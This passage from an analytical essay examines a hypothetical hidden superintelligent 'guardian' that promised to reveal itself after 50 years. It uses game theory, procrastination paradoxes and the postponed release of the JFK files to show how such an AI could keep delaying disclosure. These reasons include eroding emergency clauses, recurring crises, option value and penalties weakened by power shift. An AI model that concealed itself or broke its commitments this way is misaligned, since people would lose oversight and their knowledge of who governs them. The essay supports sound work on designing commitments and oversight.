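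A guardian would make the promise whatever it intended, so the team need other evidence to estimate p. They might ask it to show good faith by giving up something valuable before the launch. Patell and Guest argue that such sacrifices cannot separate restrained states from aggressive ones, because an aggressive state has more to gain from looking restrained. The same is true in the launch game, where a guardian that means to hide would give up as much as 110 for a launch and one that means to disclose would give up at most 100. Any sacrifice large enough to deter the dishonest guardian would therefore also deter the honest one.

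### Whether good intentions help

The guardian's payoffs again represent its estimate of human good, so it stays hidden because it believes people are slightly better off that way.

Benevolence solves the problem if the guardian, like the team, ranks disclosure above hiding. The guardian would then reveal itself in year 50 with or without a promise.

This may seem to contradict Kydland and Prescott, whose policymakers share the public's objective and still get poor results. Stokey (2003), in *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, remarks that complaints about government are easy to understand if the ruler is a greedy despot or the citizens have conflicting goals. Kydland and Prescott's result is more surprising because it holds even when all households are identical.

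The likely explanation is that those households decide separately. A family that builds on the flood plain gets a house by the river and pays only a small share of the cost of the dam, so it builds even if the families as a group would be better off if none of them did. The team, by contrast, makes one joint decision about one launch. If the team and the guardian rank the outcomes the same way, working backwards leads both to the outcome they like best.

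If their rankings differ, the guardian may break its promise despite good intentions. It may have learned something by year 50 that would have changed the team's minds too. It may also have different values. The team may think it bad for people to be wrong about who runs their world, however content they are, while the guardian counts only how content they are. Tegmark's protector god seems to lean toward the guardian's view. A more intelligent guardian might predict better what will make people happy, but that would not settle whether happiness is all that matters.

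A guardian that picked whichever option scored higher would hide even if it saw hiding as only 1 point better than disclosure. In the original game, it would disclose if it also counted breaking its word as a loss of more than 10 points.

### Power shift and type shift

So far we have assumed that the guardian's payoffs stay the same from year 0 to year 50. Patell and Guest give two reasons to doubt that this would be true of a state that acquires overwhelming power through AI.

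They use "power shift" for the problem that incentives that work on a state today may be trivial to it once it has no rivals. A fine that would hurt now might hardly matter after AI has caused enormous economic growth. In the launch game, a penalty for staying hidden has to be worth more than 10 to the guardian. Suppose the team arrange for it to lose data centres worth 15 to it if it hasn't revealed itself by the end of year 50. That penalty would be large enough in year 0. But if the guardian has a thousand times as much computing power by year 50, losing those data centres may hardly matter to it. The team would have to set a penalty that will still be large enough in year 50, before they know what the guardian will own by then.

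Patell and Guest expect that even a dominant state would lose something by breaking its word, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been admired. This is less reassuring in the case of a hidden superintelligence, because people can't resent a guardian they don't know exists.

"Type shift" is their term for a change in what the state wants, which can happen when new leaders take over or existing leaders change their minds. Rivals may also suspect that the chance to dominate will make a state more aggressive. In their model, a rival decides whether to attack before the state becomes too strong. Let p now be the chance that a restrained state turns aggressive, c the rival's cost of fighting now, and V the rival's loss if the state later exploits its power. The rival holds back only if pV, its expected loss from waiting, is at most c, which means p ≤ c/V. A signal that would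 have reassured the rival if the state's aims were fixed may fail once p is large enough.

The team's choice has a similar threshold. If they are certain the guardian would disclose today, they should launch as long as the chance that it changes its mind by year 50 is below 75%. Small yearly risks can build up past that limit. Say the team are 90% sure the guardian would disclose today, and each year brings a 2% chance that its aims change for good. The chance of disclosure in year 50 is then 0.9 × 0.98⁵⁰, or about 33%, and they should launch. With a yearly risk of 3%, it is about 20%, and they should not. Over the 200 years that Goertzel proposed for his AI Nanny, a yearly risk of 1% would leave about a 12% chance of disclosure.

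Patell and Guest write about states, mainly the United States, and only part of their analysis applies to a guardian. The power shift problem seems to apply in full, and probably more strongly, because the guardian starts as a team's project and ends up stronger than every government.

Type shift is harder to judge. A guardian doesn't face elections or retire. It could store a precise record of its original aims and check itself against that record, which no government can do. However, it may also rewrite itself or build successors many times in 50 years, and each revision could alter those aims. Patell and Guest add that officials have no experience of power like that which advanced AI might give them. A newly launched guardian would also lack such experience.

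Their more hopeful points don't apply well to the guardian. They note that rivals might expect to catch up eventually, so restraint would only have to last until then, and that regular diplomacy can give rivals fresh evidence of a state's intentions. In the running case, however, nobody catches up with the guardian. The team could keep talking to it and might notice in year 30 that it no longer wanted to disclose, but by then they could do nothing about it.

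### When a fixed date is the wrong plan

Sticking rigidly to a planned date can also go badly wrong, so missing it is not always a failure. Strotz argued that people don't bind their future selves more often because they don't know what they will want or what opportunities they will have. They are therefore willing to give something up to keep their options open.

Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this trade-off in a model of saving. A person expects to learn more about their needs later, which is a reason to leave choices open, but also expects temptation, which is a reason to remove some of them. Amador and colleagues look for the best set of choices to keep. They explain that without temptation, keeping every choice open would be strictly better than fixing one in advance. When there is temptation, the best arrangement always includes a minimum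 level of saving.

They mention paternalism as another application of their model, though not AI. Applied to the guardian, their result suggests that a guardian with no temptation to hide should be free to choose when to disclose, since it would use what it learned by year 50 only to pick a better time. For a guardian that might be tempted, the counterpart of minimum saving would be minimum disclosure. It might have to reveal its existence and powers by year 50 whatever happened, but could use its judgment about when to publish details that might endanger someone.

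Two later papers develop this trade-off. Halac and Yared study governments that are biased toward spending and are the only ones able to see how badly the economy needs help. They point out that no fiscal constitution can give instructions for every shock, so some discretion may be best. Likewise, only the guardian would be able to see most of the emergencies it might cite.

*A Comment on Commitment vs. Flexibility* (Ambrus and Egorov, 2013) corrects two of the 2006 results and shows that the best contract can involve "money-burning", the deliberate waste of resources, in more cases than the original paper stated. Waste can be useful because it discourages false claims of urgent need. A promise could similarly allow the guardian to delay only if it accepted some loss. The power shift problem would then return, because the loss would have to be one the guardian still noticed in year 50.

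Whether the team should want an exception for emergencies depends on how likely emergencies are and how honestly the guardian would use the exception. Suppose there is a 5% chance that disclosure in year 50 would set off a catastrophe worth −1,000 to the team. Suppose also, generously, that the team could make a rigid promise binding. That promise would be worth 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 7. An exception that the guardian used honestly would raise this to 0.95 × 60 − 0.05 × 20 = 56, because the guardian would stay hidden in an emergency (for good, on a pessimistic assumption). A guardian that abused the exception would never disclose, and the launch would be worth −20. On these numbers, the team should prefer the exception if they are more than about 36% confident that the guardian would use it honestly. If the chance of a catastrophe is only 1%, they need to be about 88% confident.

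Kydland and Prescott argue for rules, and suggest making them slow and difficult to change except in an emergency. They also want the rules to be simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them. An emergency exception for the guardian would lack that public check, because hardly anyone would know the rule existed.

In some cases, the guardian would still be right to miss its date. Having already secured its launch is not a good reason, because disclosure was a condition of the launch. Nor is anything the team already took into account in year 0. For example, the team could see then that people might be happier not knowing, and they asked for disclosure anyway.

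A new and temporary danger is a better reason to delay. Suppose that in year 50 two nuclear powers are days from war, and each would mistake the guardian for the other's secret weapon if it revealed itself. By their own values, the team would almost certainly want it to wait until the crisis had passed, but no longer.

One way to test a reason for breaking the promise is to ask whether the team would still have launched the guardian if the guardian had named that exception in year 0. The team could probably have accepted "unless it would start a nuclear war", but would not have accepted "unless I think people are better off not knowing", because that leaves the guardian free to do whatever it would have done without a promise.

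## Reasons to postpone that recur at every date

A guardian that missed its date because of a nuclear crisis could still reveal itself a year later, once the crisis was over. But other reasons for postponing are at least as good in year 51 as in year 50, so a guardian that accepts one of them once will probably accept it every year. It could do so without lying to anyone or having bad values.

### Resentment, dependence and readiness

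Disclosure would shock people, and many would resent the deception. Each year of hiding probably adds to the resentment, because the guardian makes more decisions on people's behalf and lets more people die to protect its cover. Suppose disclosure always brings 60 points of benefit, and resentment takes away 1 point for every year of concealment. Disclosure is then worth 60 points at launch, 10 in year 50 and nothing in year 60, and after that it does net harm.

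If the guardian is certain to disclose eventually, growing resentment gives it a reason to hurry, since disclosing in year 50 is worth one point more than disclosing in year 51. But if it can also stay hidden forever, it no longer has a reason to disclose once it is ten years late. In this example, resentment therefore doesn't start the delay, but it can make a delay that started for another reason permanent. The example assumes that resentment grows steadily, but people who learn in year 200 that a machine averted a war in year 3 may feel about it much as they feel about other old wars.

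People can also come to depend on help they don't know about. If the guardian quietly defuses every dangerous confrontation, governments see decades of peace and may decide to spend less on diplomacy and on safeguards against accidental launches. They would then cope worse without the guardian than they would have at the start. This dependence is a reason to stay hidden only if disclosure would weaken the help. It might do so because the public could demand that the guardian stop, or because some of its methods work only while people mistake them for luck. The guardian could reduce the dependence by gradually withdrawing before year 50, but it would have to let some preventable disasters happen.

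Good guidance may also keep people from becoming ready for disclosure, because people and institutions learn partly from mistakes and near misses. After the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between them. A guardian that had prevented the crisis would probably have prevented the hotline too. If the team had asked for disclosure "when humanity is ready", the guardian might wait forever for a readiness that its own success was preventing. With a fixed date, it could still argue for postponing in year 50 because people weren't ready, and it might well be right.

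### There is always some crisis

The guardian could also point to whatever crisis is under way when the date arrives. How long this delays disclosure depends on what it counts as a crisis. If it postpones only for the kind of crisis that occurs in one year out of ten, it will probably reach a year without one almost immediately.

But suppose the superintelligence waits for a year without a crisis, and it watches for 20 kinds, each with a 10% chance of occurring in any year, independently of the others. The chance that none occurs in a given year is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, so it would wait about eight years on average. With 50 kinds, the chance falls to about 0.5%, and the average wait is nearly 200 years. A superintelligence can presumably think of more things that might go wrong than the team can, so its foresight could make it wait longer.

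### The value of keeping the option open

Uncertainty is a more general reason for the guardian to wait. In *Investment under Uncertainty* (1994), the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck study firms that can invest now or later but cannot fully recover what they invest. A firm that invests now gives up the chance to wait for better information. Economists call the value of that chance option value, and because of it a firm may sensibly hold back from a project that it expects to be profitable. The guardian is in a similar position, because it can't undo disclosure but can always disclose next year.

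Suppose that in year 50 disclosure is equally likely to be worth +60 or −40, and that staying hidden forever is worth 0. Disclosing now is worth 0.5 × 60 − 0.5 × 40 = +10. If the guardian waits a year, it loses 5 but learns which value is correct. It then discloses only if the value is +60, so waiting is worth 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 0 − 5 = +25. The guardian therefore waits, even though it expects disclosing now to do good. It would disclose on time only if it counted breaking its word as a loss of more than 15.

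This justifies only one year of delay. In year 51 the guardian has nothing left to learn, so it either discloses or decides to stay hidden for good. A little uncertainty doesn't justify even one year. If the possible outcomes were +30 and −10, disclosing now would still be worth +10, and waiting would be worth the same (0.5 × 30 − 5 = 10). If the gap between the outcomes were any narrower, the guardian should disclose at once.

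The guardian will keep waiting only if new questions replace the ones it has answered. Suppose that each year's news raises or lowers the value of disclosure by 50, with equal chances, and that the news never stops coming. Each year the guardian can disclose, wait at a cost of 5, or give up and stay hidden for good. The table shows what waiting is worth if it makes the best choice in every later year:

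| Value of disclosing now | Value of waiting | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| +110 | 109 | Disclose |
| +60 | 68 | Wait |
| +10 | 36 | Wait |
| −40 | 14 | Wait |
| −90 | 2 | Wait |
| −140 | −4 | Stay hidden for good |

In the first example, the guardian disclosed once it learned that disclosure was worth +60. Here it waits at +60, because next year might bring +110, and if the news is bad it can keep waiting. Starting from +10, it decides after six years on average and discloses 60% of the time.

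So even constant new uncertainty doesn't make the guardian wait forever if waiting does enough harm. If waiting were harmless, the guardian might never stop. Given unlimited time, a value that moves up and down at random like this will reach any level, so the guardian could always do better by holding out for a higher one. A guardian that thinks people are happier not knowing may well see no harm in waiting, or even count it as a benefit.

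The first example also assumes that a year of waiting reveals how disclosure would go. But the guardian may be able to learn how people react to the truth only by telling them. If it learned nothing during the year, waiting would be worth 10 − 5 = 5, and it should disclose now. It could perhaps learn more by telling a few confidants and watching what they do.

Concealment is partly irreversible too, because everyone who dies during the extra year dies without finding out who was running their world, and the guardian can't make up for that later. Disclosure is irreversible only if the guardian refuses to erase people's memories.

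### Endless delay without weakness of will

Strotz explained procrastination by people's tendency to overvalue the near future. *Choice and Procrastination* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 2000) likewise studies a person who is only partly aware of their own self-control problems. But a guardian with perfect self-control could also delay forever.

Futility Closet's *Alcohol Problem* (2013) reproduces a 1983 example from the philosopher John Pollock, who asks when we should drink a bottle of EverBetter Wine, which keeps improving forever. Whatever day the owner picks, a later day would be better. If she always waits for a better day, she never drinks it. Similarly, a guardian might always be able to prepare its disclosure a little better, by improving the explanation or choosing a calmer year.

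The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar choice. An agent can produce one unit of value now or postpone, then two units or postpone, then three, and so on. An agent that always prefers the option with more value postpones every time and produces nothing. Discounting the future doesn't help, because the numbers already include any discount for delay. An agent that settled for a fixed amount would at least stop postponing. A guardian that settled for 50 units, for example, would disclose at the fiftieth choice.

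An agent can keep postponing forever even if it loses something by waiting. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step, but the agent must give up a fixed amount of utility each step to maintain it. If the reservoir starts at 1 and the agent gives up 1 per step, then after ten steps the reservoir holds 1,024 and the agent has given up 10. Waiting one more step always looks worthwhile, so an agent that believes it has unlimited time never uses the reservoir and keeps giving up utility to maintain it.

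Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, discuss a similar puzzle called "Trumped". God offers Donald, who is in Purgatory, two days in Heaven if he first spends a day in Hell. Heaven is as pleasant as Hell is unpleasant, so he accepts. The next evening God offers him two more days in Heaven if he spends another day in Hell before collecting any of his reward. Donald accepts every offer and spends eternity in Hell. They reply that he ignored the offers he would accept later. Each deal is good on its own, but not if he will accept all the rest.

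A guardian that avoids this mistake runs into another problem. Suppose each year of hiding does 1 unit of harm and makes the eventual disclosure 2 units better. The guardian should then wait if it expects to disclose in some later year, and disclose now if it expects never to. But next year's guardian can reason the same way and disclose then, which makes it better to wait this year. Unless it can bind itself, the guardian can't settle on a definite prediction of its own behaviour.

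Arntzenius and colleagues then give a case in which the agent takes her future choices into account and still ends up badly off. Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many pieces. Eve wants as much apple as possible, but God will expel her from the Garden if she takes infinitely many pieces. She is better off taking any given piece, whatever she does about the others. Arntzenius and colleagues conclude that if she makes the choices one at a time, and is sure that none of them affects the later ones, rationality requires her to take every piece.

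They add that planning to take only the first million pieces wouldn't help Eve, because after the millionth she would have a compelling reason to take the next one. The guardian is in a similar position in year 50. Disclosure differs from refusing a piece of apple because it ends the series, whereas Eve can refuse one piece and take the next. But the guardian can still revise a plan to stop at 50 years when the time comes, just as Eve can revise a plan to stop at a million pieces.

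*Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) calls this kind of problem a discontinuity at infinity. Each choice in a sequence seems reasonable, but the limit of the sequence is much worse than those choices suggest. For the guardian, disclosure in year 1,000 might be better than disclosure in year 100, but never disclosing would lose everything the preparation was for.

Arntzenius and colleagues recommend self-binding as the cure. They argue that an agent who comes to ruin because she can't bind herself may still be perfectly rational. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, suggests rejecting their claim that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only when the agent can't bind itself. The dispute matters to anyone designing a guardian, since Meacham's view allows the designer to fault the rule and look for another. It matters less to the team after launch,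 because a guardian that never reveals itself is no better for them if it is rational.

### Trusting a later self to do it

In Eliezer Yudkowsky's procrastination paradox, an agent fails to act because it trusts its successors to do so. The paradox involves an endless line of agents, each of which can press a button. They all want it pressed eventually, but none of them cares when. Each agent presses the button unless it can prove that a later agent will.

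The first agent reasons as follows:

1. The next agent follows the same rule, so it will either press the button or prove that a later agent will.
2. Whatever the next agent proves is true.
3. So someone after me will press the button.
4. So I don't need to.

Every later agent can reason the same way, so nobody ever presses the button. Each agent relies on the next to press it, but no agent's trust is based on an actual press.

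Agents can avoid the paradox by trusting their successors less. The formal systems in an endless chain cannot all be sound if each accepts everything the next one proves. If each agent trusts only agents that use a weaker proof system, the standard ways of ranking such systems allow only a finite chain. The last agent then has no successor to rely on and has to press the button itself.

The guardian could make the same mistake by treating its future selves as the later agents. In year 50 it trusts the guardian of year 51 to disclose, in year 51 it trusts the guardian of year 52, and so on, without ever deciding to break its promise. If it rewrites itself over the years, it also has to trust successor systems that may not share its aims.

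The paradox assumes that it doesn't matter when someone presses the button. But the promise gives a date, so a guardian that took the date seriously in year 50 would not keep postponing for this reason. If it missed the date and decided that revealing itself late was still better than never doing so, it could begin postponing indefinitely in year 51.

### What a deadline would change

A real deadline would end the delay in each of these cases. If someone will pour the wine away after day 100, its owner should drink it on day 100. The last agent in a finite line presses the button because it can't leave that to anyone else. But all the earlier agents can still wait, so the button stays unpressed until the end. If the only real deadline is the death of the Sun, a guardian that reasons this way could hide for billions of years and still reveal itself in time.

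A promise to disclose in year 50 would work as a deadline only if the guardian could not disclose in year 51, or if disclosure were worth much less by then.

The risk of losing the chance to disclose could also make the guardian stop waiting. Suppose that disclosing after *t* years is worth *t* points, and that each year there is a 1% chance that the guardian breaks down or someone exposes it, after which disclosure is worth nothing. Waiting another year is better as long as 0.99 × (*t* + 1) is greater than *t*, which is true until about year 99. With a 2% risk, the guardian would wait until about year 49, so it would disclose roughly on time without any promise. With a 0.1% risk, it would wait until about year 999. A guardian that is good at surviving and hiding therefore has less reason to hurry.

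Each step can look worthwhile even when the number of steps is finite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Warren Quinn's "self-torturer", who wears a device with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each increase adds too little electric current for him to feel the difference and earns him $10,000. He can never permanently go back down. At each setting he prefers to go up by one, but at the top he would be in agony, which he would not accept for $10 million.

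The guardian could treat years of delay in the same way. People who have lived under a secret ruler for 50 years might barely notice the harm from a 51st, while the guardian sees a definite benefit from waiting. If it delayed for another 950 years, few people would say that it had kept its promise in any meaningful sense. Setting a final date in year 1,000 would not prevent this. The team need to choose an acceptable date in advance, and the guardian has to reveal itself then, even though waiting one more year still looks slightly better.

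### How an emergency clause wears away

An emergency clause, such as "unless disclosure would cause a catastrophe", may not stay limited to real emergencies. The political philosopher Dorota Mokrosinska explains why in *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), which discusses democratic governments that keep secrets because they consider it necessary. This practice can be defended by threshold deontology, the view that a moral rule applies until the harm from following it reaches a certain level, after which preventing the harm takes priority.

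A threat may eventually appear that nobody considered when they set the threshold. Officials then have to reconsider the threshold, and may lower it. They can do the same each time a new threat appears, until the rule no longer constrains them.

Mark Tushnet, as Mokrosinska reports, makes a similar argument about law. He asks us to list the emergencies that would justify suspending the law, and then to imagine one not on the list. The government could claim that the new emergency justifies suspending the list as well. Tushnet concludes that emergency powers that appear to have legal limits are unlimited.

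Mokrosinska gives the example of the British government refusing to release minutes of Cabinet discussions about military action in Iraq. Freedom of information law let ministers veto disclosure in exceptional circumstances. The Information Commissioner warned that if ministers kept using the veto, disclosures of the most significant Cabinet proceedings would always count as exceptional. A guardian's disclosure would be more significant than the release of any Cabinet minutes, so the guardian could regard every date as exceptional.

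Suppose the clause allows a delay if disclosure has at least a 10% chance of starting a war. In year 50 the chance is 8%, but disclosure might also set off a financial panic, which the team never considered. The guardian judges that the two dangers together are as bad as a 10% chance of war, and it waits. In year 51 the danger is only slightly smaller than the one that justified waiting the year before, so it waits again. After enough of these steps, the guardian could treat ordinary tension between two countries as sufficient reason to wait, even though, as with the self-torturer, no single step looked unreasonable.

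Mokrosinska's argument shows that a threshold can fall, but not that it must. A guardian could also raise its threshold after finding that last year's delay had achieved nothing. She points out that officials easily exaggerate the need for secrecy, but a well-meaning guardian might not. However, the guardian in the launch game slightly preferred hiding, and a slight preference could settle close calls in favour of delay year after year.

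Tushnet's argument also applies to promises with no emergency clause. If an unforeseen emergency can suspend a list of exceptions, it can also suspend a promise that allows none. So deleting the clause wouldn't restrain a guardian that accepts necessity as a reason to break rules. The argument does show that the team should not rely only on the guardian's honesty in year 50, because a guardian could use the clause honestly the first time and still gradually weaken it over the following decades.

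### Telling a justified postponement from the rest

Some postponements would still be right. Mokrosinska allows for this in the case of governments, using the philosopher David Owen's distinction between justification and vindication. An act is justified by reasons the agent could have given in advance, and vindicated if no such reasons were available but the agent, all things considered, has no cause to regret it. A vindicated act remains morally wrong, even if people are glad that someone did it. Mokrosinska's paper *Necessary but Illegitimate* also examines the appeal to necessity, and its title is her verdict on the secrets of democracies.

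Under this distinction, a guardian could claim justification if it delayed because of a danger named in its emergency clause, but could hope only for vindication if it delayed because of something nobody had foreseen. Mokrosinska suggests that secrecy may be vindicated if the political community has no reason to regret it, and she raises the possibility that the public could judge it afterwards. The public can't judge a delay they never hear about, so a guardian that hoped for their verdict would eventually have to disclose the delay.

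The guardian could also ask whether its reason would still apply next year. "People are happier not knowing" probably would, so it is a reason never to disclose, and the guardian should not present it as a reason for a short delay. A nuclear standoff is different because the guardian can say in advance what would end it, such as both sides standing down their forces.

The guardian should also ask whether waiting helps. Waiting may help with a standoff, but it probably makes resentment worse. Dependence will get worse too unless the guardian uses the time to reduce it. If the guardian says people are not ready, it should be preparing them, such as by letting them deal with smaller crises on their own.

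A written record of its predictions would help a hidden superintelligence catch its own mistakes. Suppose that each time it postpones, it estimates a 50% chance that it will be able to disclose the following year. If those estimates were right and the years were independent, ten years in a row would pass without disclosure only about once in 1,000 cases. After ten such years, it should suspect that its predictions are biased. If it kept the record honestly, people could also use it to check its excuses after disclosure.

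These tests would not catch a series of real but unrelated temporary crises. The team could deal with those by limiting postponements to, say, three of one year each. The guardian could still try to override the limit by claiming necessity, but it would find "three" harder to reinterpret than "catastrophe". The limit would also force the guardian to disclose during a fourth emergency if one came in year 53. If emergencies occur independently in one year out of ten, the chance of one in each of the four years from 50 to 53 is only 1 in 10,000, but it is much higher if a single emergency can last for several years.

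## How human keepers of secrets have treated promised disclosure

The US government has tried something like a promise with a fixed date and a short list of acceptable excuses. It missed the date by more than seven years, even though Congress had written the date into law and anyone could look it up. The cases in this section are those that most resemble the guardian's promise, not a random sample, so they can show how promised disclosures are delayed but not how often.

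### A date written into law

The *President John F. Kennedy Assassination Records Collection Act of 1992*, passed almost 29 years after the assassination, required U.S. federal agencies to make their records about it public in full within another 25 years, by 26 October 2017. Only the President could extend the deadline, by certifying that release would do identifiable harm to military defence, intelligence operations, law enforcement or foreign relations, and that this harm outweighed the public interest in disclosure.

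Congress wanted an "enforceable, independent, and accountable process" because existing processes had failed. It found that the executive branch had applied the Freedom of Information Act in a way that prevented timely disclosure, and that an executive order had eliminated the government's schedules for declassifying old material. Congress's own records on the killing would otherwise have stayed closed until at least 2029.

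The Act set up a Review Board of five private citizens who had not worked on any earlier official inquiry into the assassination. The President could remove them only for cause, and a removed member could challenge the removal in court. The Board could examine agencies' files, ask the Attorney General to subpoena witnesses, and demand a written explanation for any record that an agency had destroyed. It had to order a record's release unless there was "clear and convincing evidence" for waiting, and if it allowed a delay, it had to recommend a date or event that would end the delay.

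However, the President could overrule the Board on executive-branch records, and the Board was temporary. It closed on 30 September 1998, according to *Tucker Carlson and the MAGA Rift*, an article in JFK Facts, a newsletter that follows the records. When the deadline arrived 19 years later, the independent Board no longer existed, and the decision belonged to the President, whose own agencies wanted to keep the secrets.

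### What happened when the date came

President Trump signed the memorandum *Temporary Certification for Certain Records* (Federal Register, 2017) on the day of the disclosure deadline. He ordered "that the veil finally be lifted", but accepted every redaction the agencies had proposed. He made the option-value argument for waiting, writing that he had no choice that day because the alternative was to allow "potentially irreversible harm" to national security.

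That was the first of five postponements. Trump made the first two and President Biden made the rest.

| Date of postponement | New deadline | What the extra time was for |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October 2017 | 26 April 2018 | Agencies would re-examine every redaction |
| 26 April 2018 | 26 October 2021 | Agencies would re-examine them again |
| 22 October 2021 | 15 December 2022 | The pandemic had slowed the review |
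| 15 December 2022 | 30 June 2023 for some records, none for others | More work on some redactions |
| 30 June 2023 | None | Release would follow once certain conditions were met |

Both presidents accepted that the case for secrecy was getting weaker. Trump wrote in the Federal Register's *Certification for Certain Records* (2018) that the need for protection "can only grow weaker with the passage of time", then extended secrecy by three and a half years. Biden made the same point in the Federal Register's *Temporary Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records* (2021) before adding almost 14 months. The Archivist, who heads the National Archives, had told him that the pandemic had delayed the work and that nobody should make these decisions in haste. Even records that no agency wanted to withhold had to wait until 15 December 2021, out of respect for the anniversary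 of the assassination.

A well-meaning official could have given any of these reasons, and some of the extra time was useful. By 2021, as Biden noted, the Archives had released more than 250,000 records in full, over 90% of the collection. In the Federal Register's *Certifications Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records* (2022), five years after the deadline, he reported that agencies had reviewed almost 16,000 redacted records and decided they could release more than 70% in full. Some of the information may still have been sensitive in 2017, but it seems unlikely that most of it was, since it concerned events more than half a century old.

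The last two postponements also replaced the date with conditions. Each agency wrote a "Transparency Plan" listing the events or circumstances that would trigger release, and the National Archives reviewed the plans. In the Federal Register's *Certification Regarding Disclosure of Information in Certain Records* (2023), Biden called this his final certification and said that his administration was "fulfilling the promise of transparency". The National Archives (2023) put the plans online, so the public could at least read them. But release now depended on conditions drafted by the agencies that held the secrets. In year 50, the guardian could likewise replace its date with a condition such as "when humanity is ready".

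### The release, and what it left out

On 23 January 2025, at the start of his second term, Trump ordered a full release. In the Federal Register's *Declassification of Records Concerning the Assassinations of President John F. Kennedy* (2025), he listed all five postponements, including his own two, and called the release "long overdue". On 18 March the government released about 80,000 pages without redactions, according to *Previously-Classified President John F. Kennedy Assassination Collection Records Now Released* (2025), a statement from ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies. The National Archives (2025) made them available in under 24 hours.

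The legal standard for withholding files was the same in 2025 as in 2017. The files were seven years older and presumably a little safer to release, but the main change seems to have been that the President was now willing to overrule the agencies. If so, the deadline gave him a reason to act and created a public record of delay that he had to answer for, but it could not force him to release the files.

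The release was also incomplete. ODNI said that records under court seal, grand jury material and some tax records would have to wait. Fortune (2025) quoted Jefferson Morley, vice president of the Mary Ferrell Foundation, which keeps an archive of assassination files. He welcomed the release but said it lacked two-thirds of the promised files, along with 500 tax records and all of some recently discovered FBI files. More batches followed, and by the Foundation's count, reported in JFK Facts' *Week in Review*, the Archives had posted 2,709 documents by the end of January 2026.

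In August 2026 the Archives released more than 120 hours of recordings of the Review Board's closed meetings. A contributor to JFK Facts' *Week in Review* played one and heard ten minutes of high-pitched tone in place of material censored on national security grounds. The Board had existed to get secrets released, but the government was still withholding parts of its discussions almost 28 years after it closed.

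Nobody outside the government can say exactly how much is still missing. JFK Facts reports that some researchers suspect thousands of files are missing, but doubts the number is that high. It also says the Archives for years ignored release dates the Board had set for tens of thousands of records. Outsiders would find it even harder to tell what was missing from a guardian's account of its own past.

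In 2026, a task force of the House of Representatives examined in a 73-page report whether the delays had prevented any harm. According to JFK Facts' *Congress Releases Report on Status of JFK Assassination Files*, it found "no evidence" that the latest releases had harmed the United States. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Morley helped to write the report after years of pressing for the files, and damage to an intelligence operation might never become public. A release that was harmless in 2025 might also have done some harm in 2017. Still, all five postponements rested on predictions of grave harm, and nobody on the task force could point to any.

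### When doing nothing means disclosure

The United States also has a general rule for old secrets. Under Executive Order 13526, published in the White House's *Classified National Security Information* (2010), classified records of permanent historical value lose their classification on 31 December of the year they turn 25, whether or not anyone has reviewed them. An official who forgets about a file or keeps putting off a decision therefore loses the power to keep it secret. A guardian in year 50, by contrast, stays hidden if it does nothing.

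The full text of the order, on the website of the Information Security Oversight Office, which helps supervise the system, lists the exceptions. An agency head can exempt information in nine categories, including the identity of human sources, the design of weapons and anything whose release would seriously harm foreign relations. The agency must apply at least a year in advance, explain why the information must stay secret, and name either a date or an "independently verifiable event" for its release. An appeals panel can refuse, but the agency can then appeal to the President, and the information stays secret in the meantime.

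The acceptable reasons become fewer as the records age. At 50 years, only two standing exemptions remain, for human sources and for key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction, although agencies can propose others in extraordinary cases. At 75 years, an agency needs the panel's formal approval to keep anything secret. This is roughly the opposite of an emergency clause that each new crisis loosens. The team could copy this narrowing by letting the guardian cite several kinds of danger in year 50, only one or two in year 55, and none after year 60.

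Some of the smaller, technical exceptions can add many years. For records in a single block of files, the 25 years run from the date of the newest record. If a block contains records from 1980 to 1995, the oldest one stays classified until the end of 2020, when it is 40 years old. A guardian could abuse a rule like this by treating everything it has done as one continuous operation, so that each new intervention restarted the waiting period.

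Another provision limits delay. When the National Declassification Center refers a record to an agency with an interest in it, the agency has one year to decide whether the information should stay secret. If it misses that deadline, it loses its claim to secrecy.

In *21st Century Government*, the White House described the order as the first to establish that no records may remain classified indefinitely, and said it provided "enforceable deadlines". But an executive order is a President's instruction to his own officials, and any later President can replace it. President Clinton created the automatic declassification system in April 1995, and David explains in *Can We Finally See Those Records?* that later orders had already pushed back its deadlines and added grounds for exemption. Relatively few high-level records reached the public. Hobbes argued that a sovereign is not bound by laws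 he can repeal, and US presidents have been in much the same position with these deadlines.

The current order has also drawn criticism. In September 2026 the Knight First Amendment Institute's *It's Past Time to Fix Overclassification. Here's Where to Start* still described the declassification system as broken. The Institute campaigns for openness, so its criticism is unsurprising, but David's history suggests the same problem.

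### A reason that never expires

Britain's refusal to release the Cabinet minutes on Iraq involved a legal right to information and a ministerial veto, but no promised date for disclosure. The meetings took place in March 2003, and the Attorney General, Dominic Grieve, issued his reasons for withholding the minutes in July 2012. Mokrosinska quotes his argument that ministers must have the confidence to challenge one another in private, and that the conventions protecting Cabinet discussions matter most when the subject is most sensitive.

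In the Kennedy case, both presidents conceded that the need for secrecy fades with age. Grieve's argument is mainly that ministers who see old minutes released may speak less freely at future difficult meetings, and there will always be more of those meetings. The harm might shrink as the people involved leave politics, but the argument doesn't imply a date by which the harm will be small enough to allow release.

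A guardian would have trouble honestly arguing that revealing its methods would spoil its future secret work. That argument works only for a keeper that expects to need secrecy again, and the guardian's disclosure is meant to end its concealment. If the guardian makes this argument in year 50, it has already decided to go on working in secret.

People knew that the Cabinet minutes existed, so they could ask for them and object when the government refused. Mokrosinska also discusses a harder secret to challenge, in which the Polish government would neither confirm nor deny that the CIA had run secret sites in Poland between 2002 and 2004. The US National Security Agency's mass surveillance programme became public because Edward Snowden leaked it. An access law does little for people who have no idea what to request, and in the running case nobody would know.

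### Parents and experimenters

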